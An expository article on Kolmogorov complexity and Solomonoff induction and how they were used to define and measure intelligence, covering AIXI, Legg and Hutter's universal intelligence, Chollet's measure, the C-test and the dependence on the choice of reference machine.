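# Program length as a measure of minds: Kolmogorov complexity in early arguments about AI and its safety

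## What are Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Mathematicians devised the measure in the 1960s for strings of symbols, such as the digits of a number or the text of a novel. Between about 2000 and 2012, several people who worked on artificial intelligence, or worried about it, applied it to minds. If a mind is a kind of program, it has a length, and that length might indicate, for example, how hard the mind would be to build or how much extra code it would take to make it safe.

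Ray Solomonoff, who had studied physics in Chicago and attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, developed the first of the tools because he wanted a general theory of prediction. He set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions in 1963 and 1964, while looking for a definition of information that would apply to an individual object and not only to a statistical population. Gregory Chaitin arrived at the definition independently a little later. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, but Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, examine the question of priority in detail and credit Solomonoff, as Kolmogorov (1968) himself did in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory*.

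A generation later, others applied the idea to AI. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method of prediction with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer can run. Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, based a definition of intelligence on program length. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others around the Singularity Institute used the same mathematics in arguments about self-improving machines and about human values. The institute, a non-profit, began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the development of AI and turned to its risks some years later.

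### Program length on a fixed machine

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough memory and time. Alan Turing described one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop would count as one if its memory never ran out. Pick one such machine, call it the reference machine U, and feed it programs written in 0s and 1s. Then K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print the string x and stop:

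K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p and U(p) is its output. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) adds the now standard condition that no valid program may be the beginning of another. This ensures that the machine can always detect where a program ends and that the probabilities defined later sum to at most 1.

The choice of machine obviously affects the count. A task that takes one line in Python may take twenty in C. But it affects the count only so much. Suppose someone has written a Python interpreter in C, and the interpreter is 100,000 bits long. Put it in front of any Python program and the result is a C program that does the same thing. So the shortest C program for x is at most 100,000 bits longer than the shortest Python program for x, whatever x may be. A C interpreter written in Python gives a limit in the other direction. For any two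 reference machines U and V, then,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c is the additive constant, the largest amount by which K(x) can change when one machine replaces the other. It depends on U and V but not on x.

In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), Kolmogorov supposed that c would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for "reasonable" choices of machine. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be nearly the same whichever of these machines was used. He thought it meaningless to ask about the complexity of a string like 0110, because the constant would be far larger than the string. He gave no proof of his estimate, and no general proof is possible, because the definition allows a machine that has all of *War and Peace* built in and prints it from a one-bit program. People who measure long strings can mostly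 ignore the choice of machine, but it becomes a serious dispute when program length is used to define intelligence.

### Which strings have short programs

Take three strings of a million binary digits each: all 1s, the first million binary digits of pi, and the record of a million coin tosses.

Legg gives a 28-character C program that prints 1s forever. That is 224 bits at eight bits per character, and making it stop after a million 1s takes only a few more characters. He estimates that a program for pi would be at least ten times as long, which is still only a few thousand bits. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, the program would be a small fraction of the length of the string. Yet the digits of pi look patternless, and someone who only counted how often each digit and each run of digits appears would mistake them for coin tosses. A string of a million real coin tosses almost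 certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, so the best anyone can do is write the string out inside the program with an instruction to print it.

"Almost certainly" rests on a counting argument. There are 2^n strings of length n. To shorten one of them by k bits or more takes a program of length n − k at most, and the number of binary strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

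Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of the 2^n strings of length n, or fewer than 1 in 2^(k−1), can be shortened by k or more bits. Fewer than 1 in 512 can lose ten bits, and fewer than 1 in 2^99, a thirty-digit number, can lose a hundred. Kolmogorov used this to define randomness. In a very large set that has a short description, the random members are the ones whose complexity is close to the maximum. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* gives "the overwhelming majority of strings are patternless" as an example of an intuition that becomes a theorem only once someone defines a pattern this way.

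A mind with a short program would therefore belong to a tiny minority among strings of its size. That is no evidence against such a mind, since the digits of pi and every file that a zip program can shrink by more than a few bytes belong to the same minority. Of the three strings, the coin tosses have the highest K, although there is nothing in them to understand. High Kolmogorov complexity therefore does not mean intricacy or sophistication in the everyday sense.

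K(x) doesn't depend on running time. A program that needs longer than the age of the universe to print its answer counts no differently from one of equal length that finishes in a second. Kolmogorov called this an important disadvantage of his definition, since a very short program may reproduce its object only after a computation of "thoroughly unreal duration". He proposed studying a variant that limits running time. Resource-bounded program length is the length of the shortest program that does a job within a stated amount of computation. This quantity is more relevant to anyone who wants to build a mind, but much of the early argument about AI used K.

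### What nobody can compute or prove

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. Suppose someone had written a 10,000-bit program that did. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, calculate K for each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists, by the counting argument. The second program contains the first, plus a loop and the number one million, so it might come to 11,000 bits. But it prints a string whose shortest program is supposedly longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the program for K cannot exist.

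We can still approximate K from above, because the length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x). File compressors find such limits routinely. But we have no general way to know when to stop looking for a shorter program. A short program that has been running for a year might be about to print x, and we can't rule out all such cases because of the halting problem (no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish). Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that we can never know that a sequence is random, only that we have looked for regularities and found none, though ten more minutes of looking might reveal one.

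Chaitin (1974) turned from what can be computed to what can be proved. His paper *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* measured axioms in bits, and this work led to Chaitin's theorem. The mathematician Cristian Calude's version of the theorem covers every consistent and sound theory that has a finite specification and is strong enough for arithmetic. For each such theory there is a fixed number L such that nobody can prove within the theory that K(x) is greater than L for any particular string x, although infinitely many statements of that kind are true.

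The argument is nearly the same as the one about computing. Suppose a program lists all the proofs of the theory, stops at the first proof of a statement "K(x) > L", and prints that x. The program needs a fixed part, say 10,000 bits, for the axioms and a proof-checker, plus the number L, which takes a few dozen bits to write down if L is a million. If the theory contained a proof that some string has complexity above a million, this program of little more than 10,000 bits would find the proof and print the string. The proven statement would then be false, so a sound theory can't contain such a proof. Both arguments are based on the Berry paradox, the puzzle of "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words", a phrase that names the number in eleven. In his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin recalls telephoning Kurt Gödel to tell him about a new proof of incompleteness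 based on this paradox. Gödel replied that it didn't matter which paradox one used.

Baez (2016) calls the barrier "surprisingly low" in *Surprises in Logic*. Its exact height depends on the reference machine as well as the axioms, so L is an imperfect measure of a theory's strength. But almost all strings have complexity above it, as Chaitin remarked in an early note.

Anyone who writes a working AI in a hundred million bits has shown that the shortest program for that AI is no longer than that. But nobody can prove that a particular mind's shortest program exceeds a hundred million bits, unless L is that large for the axioms in use. Anyone arguing that minds need long programs therefore needs another approach, such as limiting running time. With such a limit, one could in principle settle the question by running every shorter program for the time allowed and checking whether any of them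 works, but in practice there would be far too many to try.

### Prediction by program length

Solomonoff wanted program length for prediction, the use that matters most for AI. He started from Bayes' rule, the standard method for learning from evidence. We give each hypothesis a starting weight, multiply that weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Legg gives the example of a coin that is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with a starting weight of one third for each possibility. After four heads in a row, the weight of the fair coin has dropped to 1/17 and that of the double-headed coin has risen to 16/17, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 33/34.

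The trouble is the one third. With three hypotheses an equal split seems harmless. With infinitely many no equal split exists, and somebody has to decide which hypotheses deserve more weight before any data come in. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the decision on the lengths of programs. Feed the reference machine a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of hitting on one particular program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves it. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with x:

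M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end.

As a simplified example of the arithmetic, suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only three programs have an output that begins that way. In reality there are more such programs, and the lengths used here are made up.

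| Program | Length | Weight | 7th digit | 8th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 for ever | 10 bits | 8/8192 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate for six digits, then print only 1s | 12 bits | 2/8192 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate for seven digits, then print only 0s | 13 bits | 1/8192 | 0 | 0 |

The programs that continue with a 0 have 9 of the 11 parts of the weight, so the next digit is a 0 with probability 9/11, about 82%. If it is a 0, the 12-bit program drops out, and the plain alternating program holds eight of the remaining nine parts. The probability of a 1 in the eighth place is then 8/9, about 89%. If a 1 does follow, only the alternating program is left. The preference for simple patterns comes from weighting programs by length. Programs that change course partway have to specify where they change, which makes them longer and so gives them less weight. The real sum includes infinitely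 many programs, some of them arbitrarily odd, but the odd ones start with very little weight.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered few rigorous results. The theorem that made the method famous came in 1978. Suppose that the digits come from some source with definite probabilities, which may be anything from a fixed rule to a biased coin, so long as a computer could calculate the probabilities. Call the source μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that specifies it. At each step t, take the gap between the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to the next digit and the true probability, square it, and average over the sequences that μ might produce. Call the result S_t. Then

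S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ).

The sum on the left has infinitely many terms, but its total is finite. If the source takes 1,000 bits to specify, the squared errors add up to less than 347 over the whole infinite sequence. The expected number of times the method misses the true probability by one half or more is therefore at most 1,386. Gács and Vitányi illustrate how broad the guarantee is with a sequence whose even-numbered digits are those of pi and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The method's probabilities approach one half on the random digits and certainty on the digits of pi, even though it starts with no information that the sequence involves pi or has two kinds of digit.

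The proof turns on one inequality. Legg writes the prior in an equivalent form ξ, a weighted mixture of all computable sources (and some others) in which each source μ has the weight 2^−K(μ). M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. Since the true source is one of the ingredients, the mixture can never give a string less than that source's share:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x)

A general result about predictors limits the total squared error to half the average of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). By the inequality, this logarithm is never larger than K(μ) · ln 2, and half of that is the limit in the theorem. The limit on the error from not knowing the source in advance is therefore proportional to K(μ). Because of the additive constant c, a different reference machine can change K(μ) by up to c bits and the limit by up to 0.35c. This change is negligible over a long sequence but may be decisive over a short one.

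Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction is the right formal account of inductive reasoning in general. But nobody can run it, because M, like K, is uncomputable. Better engineering won't help, since for any predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against an earlier programme of inductive logic, and Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, reports that people generally take it to show that no universal method of prediction is possible. Solomonoff accepted this limitation because he held that a method able to discover every describable regularity must be uncomputable, and he spent much of his later work on approximations.

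### The mind, its world and its goal

Arbital's introductory article *Solomonoff induction* includes an exact copy of the reader among the programs in Solomonoff's sum. The copy tries to guess the next digit, and its starting weight is very low because such a complex program is long. By the inequality above, if the copy takes b bits to specify, the mixture gives every sequence at least 2^−b times the probability that the copy gave it. Here a mind's program serves as a hypothesis about the world, and the formula treats it like any other. This is mathematically convenient, but it makes it easy to confuse the length of a mind with the length of something else. Writers on AI had at least three lengths in view: those of the mind's own program, the world the mind has to deal with, and the goal it is to pursue.

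A game from Legg's thesis shows that the programs for a player, its world and its goal can change separately. Someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, a player guesses whether there will be no heads, one or two, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. For fair coins, the best player has a trivially short program that always guesses one and wins half the time. A player that counts heads and adjusts to biased coins has a longer program, though the coins and the payment haven't changed. Switching to biased coins changes the world's program but not the player's. Paying for wrong guesses instead of right ones changes only the goal.

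To build a mind, one would want to know the length of the mind's own program. Even this length is ambiguous, because a grown mind consists of a learning program, present before any experience, and learned content, which can be far larger. Kolmogorov's 1965 paper already considers the "quantity of hereditary information" needed to reproduce a cockroach. He believed that his definition was the right one in principle, but doubted that anyone could get a reliable estimate from it.

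The length of the world's program is the K(μ) in the convergence theorem, and AIXI also weights the worlds it might be in by program length. A simple world can contain complex minds. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, supposes that the laws of physics fit into 500 bits. The universe would then have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500 bits, because a program containing the laws can run them and print everything. The Earth alone would have a much higher complexity, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify its location in the universe, which could take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms. The same is true of a single brain, so we can't infer the length of a mind's program from even a very short theory of everything.

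The goal also has a length, that of the shortest program that scores outcomes as better or worse. In the coin game this program is one line of code. It may be much longer for Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI designed to have goals that are good for people. He and others held that human values have no short description, a thesis known as the complexity of value, and that this accounts for most of the difficulty of building such an AI safely. Whether the goal adds to the length of the agent depends on the set-up. In Legg's model the reward reaches the agent from outside, so the goal is part of the environment's program and the agent can be as short as before. If a designer builds the goal into the AI itself, its bits count toward the AI's length.

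## Can intelligence be defined by program length?

A definition of intelligence could use the length of the mind's own program or the lengths of the problems that the mind can handle. The best-known one uses the problems. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this phrase into a formula:

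Υ(A) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(A, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

A is the agent, which can be anything, including a person pushing buttons, that chooses its next action based on its past actions, observations and rewards. An environment μ takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, which may be partly random. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. With this cap, Legg and Hutter did not need a discount rate for later rewards, which would have fixed how far ahead an intelligent agent should plan. V(A, μ) is A's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

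The remaining term, 2^−K(μ), is the weight of the environment, the same weight that Solomonoff induction gives to a possible source of data. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore score better on average, even if this expectation sometimes lowers its score.

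### Three games and two agents

Suppose E contained only three environments. Each is a game of 1,000 rounds in which the agent moves up or down and earns 1/1,000 for every correct move. In the first game, up is always correct. In the second, the correct move is the opposite of the agent's previous one. In the third, the correct moves follow the binary digits of pi, with up for 1 and down for 0. The program lengths in the table are made up and far shorter than those of real programs.

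The first agent is a learner, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed its last two moves. Nine times out of ten it plays the move with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. After the early rounds, it is right about 95% of the time in the first two games. In the third it does no better than chance, because it finds no pattern in the digits of pi. The second agent is a specialist that plays the digits of pi in every game. It is perfect in the third game and right about half the time in the others.

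| Game | Length | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up is always right | 6 bits | 16/1024 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 8 bits | 4/1024 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Digits of pi | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Υ | | | 19.5/1024 | 11/1024 |

The learner scores higher because it does well in the games with short programs, which get most of the weight. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise expected reward under the same weights.

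An environment's weight depends on the length of its program, which may not reflect how hard the environment is. For example, an intricate world that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has a long program, but any agent can master it.

The formula contains K(μ) but no K(A), so the length of the agent's program doesn't affect its score. Replacing a learner with a table that lists, for every possible history, the learner's probability of choosing each move would make the program enormously longer but leave Υ unchanged. The philosopher Ned Block had used a look-up table of this kind to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results. They also leave computing resources out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human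 merely because its brain is smaller. Υ does reward an agent for learning from little data, since slow learners lose reward in the meantime, but a high Υ is not evidence of how long or short the agent's program is.

### Grading questions and charging for knowledge

Υ is a definition and not a test, because nobody can compute K. A usable test already existed when Legg and Hutter wrote. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, but a formula sets the difficulty of each item. The formula is Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

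Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

where t(p) is the number of steps that p takes. It is a form of resource-bounded program length, and unlike K it is computable. It also has a direct interpretation as difficulty. Someone who tries out all programs in a sensible order, giving more time to shorter ones, finds p after about 2^ℓ(p) · t(p) steps, and Kt is the logarithm of that number.

On this scale the series a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12. It interleaves two patterns, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two, so the next letter is g. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter call their results intuitively reasonable.

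The test also excludes ambiguous items, a requirement that Hernández-Orallo (2026) calls unquestionability in *Artificiality's First Exam*. An item is admitted only if every program of nearly minimal length gives the same continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two programs of about equal length continue it differently. The rule "the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "one a, then each later letter twice" gives d. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the C-test is passive, because its subjects predict sequences but never have to act in a world that responds to them.

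Neither Υ nor the C-test asks how an agent came by its ability. An engineer could write the answers into the program or train it on millions of similar items. For this reason Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his score has roughly the form

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

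and he averages it over a chosen set of tasks. Program length defines everything except the skill. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and let A₀ be the system before any training. K(S | A₀) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult A₀ for free. Then

priors = [K(S) − K(S | A₀)] / K(S).

If the solution S takes 1,000 bits to specify, but only 600 given the untrained system A₀, then the system started with 40% of the solution and its priors are 0.4. Experience is the fraction of the solution that the training data add, counted step by step. Generalization difficulty is the fraction still missing given both A₀ and the shortest program that gets every training example right.

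A second system might start with only 100 relevant bits. If both systems reach the same skill, get 200 relevant bits from training, and face a generalization difficulty of 0.3, the first scores 0.3/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.5 times its skill, and the second scores 0.3/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1 times its skill. The second system is twice as intelligent on this task because it reached the same skill with half the information.

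Chollet's measure penalizes an agent only for information that bears on the task, rather than for its full length. A system that contains an encyclopedia gets almost no penalty for it if the task is a maze. So his measure, too, can give a high score to a mind with a very long program.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the value of short programs. Suppose the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is true, this rule gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The example shows that the shortest program for past data may discard information needed to classify future data. It doesn't show that longer programs generalize better, because one can easily pick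 a third point that reverses the result.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks to include. Chollet thinks that a scale for all possible minds is a mistake, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. He therefore proposes to measure AI on human tasks, starting from the knowledge humans are born with. His formulas still assume a fixed reference machine and an uncomputable K, and according to Hernández-Orallo they play no practical role in ARC, the series of puzzle tests that grew out of his paper. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and calibrated their difficulty on human performance.

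### A different reference machine

The additive constant affects all these definitions. It is a serious problem for Υ, because adding a constant to the length multiplies the weight by a factor. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) describes a simple way to rig a machine, which also works on the three games. A new machine reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the pi game. If the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the program to the old machine. The pi game now takes one bit instead of ten, and the other two games each take one bit more than before.

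| Game | New length | New weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up is always right | 7 bits | 8/1024 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 9 bits | 2/1024 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Digits of pi | 1 bit | 512/1024 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Υ | | | 265.5/1024 | 517/1024 |

The specialist is now almost twice as intelligent as the learner, although no length has changed by more than nine bits. The rigged machine is still universal, even in the strictest of the three senses that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) distinguishes. That sense requires that the machine can run any other machine's programs after reading a suitable prefix. The rigged machine can do this, with "1" as the prefix for the old machine.

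Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people choose among simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined the case without that restriction and called their results "entirely negative".

Their simplest construction adds one environment, based on the action AIXI takes first. In this environment, that action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward for ever. A new reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one. Under the new measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent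 that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

An AIXI built on the wrong machine also does badly under the original measure, which is a reply to the objection that it is unfair for the examiner to score AIXI with a different machine from the one it plans with. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as "do nothing". It then adds an environment that behaves exactly like the old mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell at the first deviation. The new environment and the old mixture are weighted 1 to ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Leike and Hutter call the result a dogmatic prior.

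While AIXI follows the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift their weights. If it deviates, it expects hell with probability 1/(1 + ε), about 99%, and its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), a little under 0.01. If it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing. In a game that rewards correct predictions of binary digits, it could stick to a policy that gets only one digit in three right, which is worse than random guessing. Some computable policies score close to the minimum of Υ, so an AIXI that is dogmatic about one of them does too. Conversely, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum of Υ on a suitably chosen machine.

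Predictors don't have this problem, because they see the next digit whatever they guessed and can eventually correct the errors caused by a bad choice of machine. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, and the dogmatic AIXI never tries the action that would show its belief is wrong.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

If the machine can be chosen to favour anything, it is unclear why the formula should count as a preference for simplicity. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has made this argument for a decade. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) puts Solomonoff's method into ordinary Bayesian form and concludes that the method can't justify Occam's razor. Sterkenburg argued that the method's distinctive feature is its assumption that the data come from an effective process, roughly one that a computer could carry out.

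Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter *Solomonoff Induction* states the argument most clearly. The set of priors we get from all universal machines is provably the same as the set we get from all computable ways of assigning starting weights to the hypotheses. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing a bias. If someone thinks that a complicated hypothesis deserves most of the weight, there is a machine on which that hypothesis has a very short program.

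Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't support favouring short programs, because the proof never uses their shortness. It requires only that the true source have some positive weight w, and the total squared error is then at most ½ ln(1/w). Setting w = 2^−K(μ) gives the limit stated earlier, but any other positive weights would also guarantee convergence. Most hypotheses must get tiny weights because the weights can't sum to more than 1, but the theorem holds whichever hypotheses those are.

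This seems right, but it shows only that the mathematics gives no independent reason to prefer simple hypotheses, not that preferring them is a bad idea. It still weakens the justification of Υ, because Legg and Hutter rely on Occam's razor for their weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their requirement of good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to the razor.

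### Natural machines, short compilers and more data

The obvious reply is that nobody would use such machines, because a machine with the pi game built in is clearly contrived. Müller tried to turn this intuition into a definition. The rigged machine can imitate the natural one after reading a single bit, but a natural machine needs all the built-in material as extra input to imitate a rigged one. If machines imitate each other at random, the process should therefore spend most of its time at the natural ones, and the fraction of time spent at each machine could serve as its weight.

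Müller proved that no such fractions exist. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so the process can move along the chain and never return. He compares the chain to a computer virus. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set. More generally, he notes that systematically swapping the names of the output strings turns a good set of machines into another that is just as good by every internal criterion. He concludes that some ambiguity will survive any attempt of this kind.

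A more modest proposal is to accept a machine only if short compilers connect it with an ordinary one in both directions. This would exclude some bad cases, such as the "indifference" machine that Leike and Hutter describe for an agent that lives m steps. Each program on that machine starts with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, so that all policies have the same expected reward over the agent's lifetime. Running ordinary programs on it takes m extra bits, or a million for a lifetime of a million steps, which is too many for a short compiler. But the dogmatic machine passes. With ε = 0.001, it needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. The compiler in the other direction has to contain the ordinary machine's description, the policy and ε, and a policy like "do nothing" is very short. Leike and Hutter add that the proposal leaves the original problem unsolved,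 since someone must still choose the ordinary machine.

Switching between ordinary programming languages can greatly change the weights in Υ. If the compiler between two languages is 100 bits long, the low end of Kolmogorov's estimate, the switch can change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The compiler's length matters most for environments with short programs, which Υ weights most heavily. Still, ordinary languages weren't designed to give a particular agent a low score, and Legg and Hutter report that the order of their simple example agents, from the random one upwards, isn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. This is a reasonable practical defence for comparisons between very unequal agents, but nobody has proved it as a theorem.

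The third reply is that the constant matters less as data accumulate. This is largely true for prediction, because Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds on every universal machine. But Sterkenburg points out that the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks only if we fix the two machines first and then let the string grow. If we fix the string first, we can choose a second machine that makes the difference in complexity as large as we like. The convergence guarantee also holds for the uncomputable ideal, and two computable approximations to it need not converge on the same predictions. A defender who uses approximations to avoid uncomputability therefore can't rely on convergence to remove the dependence on the machine.

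The reply fails altogether for Υ, because its weights are set before the agent's first move and never change. An agent can learn, and Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration helps. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, approaches the best possible average reward whichever machine it starts from. But it has to take exploratory actions even when it expects them to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. Exploration doesn't fix the measure either, because an agent that has tried the door to hell can't come back.

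### Recent work

Researchers in universal AI mostly worked around the problem in 2025 and 2026. A lemma in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that learn alongside each other, constructs a universal machine whose prior imitates one chosen environment as closely as desired over a given class of histories. The theory therefore still allows the freedom in choosing a universal machine that Leike and Hutter exploited.

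*Realism about the external world* (2026) handles the dependence on the choice of universal machine by counting only what holds on every universal machine as a prediction of its theory. This is sound for a theory of prediction, where much is the same on every machine, but applying the same rule to Υ would leave almost nothing. Leike and Hutter show that whenever two agents choose differently at some point, there is an environment that leads them to that point, then rewards either one and punishes the other. A machine that gives most of its weight to that environment will rank the rewarded agent higher, so no ranking of the two holds on every machine.

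Hernández-Orallo instead chooses a heavily biased machine on purpose. His 2026 revision of the C-test uses a language model as the reference machine, and the programs are prompts in plain language. For the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, the program might be "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to those words given the series. He then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes to reach the answer. A phrase that comes naturally to a reader of human text is therefore a short program. A list of English monarchs would need a very long program on a bare Turing machine, but here it needs only a few common words.

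He gave the test to twelve language models, with a model of only 14 billion parameters as the reference machine. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty in bits and the models' success on it was −0.79. The models' abilities on this scale correlated at 0.76 with a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The test could certify items that the strongest model couldn't solve, across a range of about 190 bits above that model's level. These are good results for a scale derived from program length, and they suggest that a well-chosen reference machine can make the constant harmless in practice. But all twelve models learned from much the same human writing as the reference machine. The test would underrate a mind that had learned from different material, because that mind would find other items easy.

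## How short can a mind's program be if computing time is free?

A program that plays perfect chess can be very short. It follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Choosing the first move would take far longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, remarks that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define precisely. He offered AIXI as a definition that covers them all. With a precise definition, the same approach also works for general intelligence, and people have proposed at least three ways to do this.

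### AIXI and AIXItl

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice of action on one line:

a_t = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_t + … + r_(t+m)] · Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions as input, reproduces the agent's whole past and one possible future. It applies Solomonoff's weighting to worlds that respond to the agent's actions. The term in square brackets is the sum of the rewards in that future, up to m steps ahead. The other sums average over what the agent might observe, and each "max" means that the agent is assumed to pick the best action available at that point.

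Suppose an agent has pressed a left button several times, earned 5 points each time, and never tried the right button. For simplicity, suppose only two programs fit this history. In the 10-bit program the right button gives 0 points, and in the 12-bit program it gives 20. The weights 2^−10 and 2^−12 are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent gives the second program a probability of one fifth. With one press remaining, the left button is expected to earn 5 points and the right button 20/5 = 4, so the agent presses left.

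With two presses left, pressing left twice earns 10. If the second program is true, pressing right first earns 40 in total, because the agent will press right again. If the first program is true, the agent presses left next and earns 5 in total. The weighted average is 8 + 4 = 12, so the agent now tries the right button first. The formula has no separate rule for exploring. Exploring raises the expected reward here only because the agent has time to use what it learns.

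Strictly speaking, AIXI has no program at all, because the real sum runs over infinitely many programs and is uncomputable. A program can approach AIXI's choice, but nobody can tell when it has arrived. Hutter therefore defined a computable version, AIXItl. Its user sets three limits: a length l for candidate programs, a time t per step, and a length l_P for proofs. Each candidate reads the history and prints an action together with a rating, which is its estimate of the reward to come. AIXItl then works as follows:

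1. Write out every binary string of length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than l.
3. Run all remaining programs on the history, for at most t computing steps each. A program that runs out of time gets a rating of 0.
4. Carry out the action with the highest rating, observe the result, and go back to step 3.

Without the proofs, a bad program could win every time by printing an enormous rating. Hutter proved that AIXItl's ratings are at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has such a proof. He lists as a limitation that the theorem doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof.

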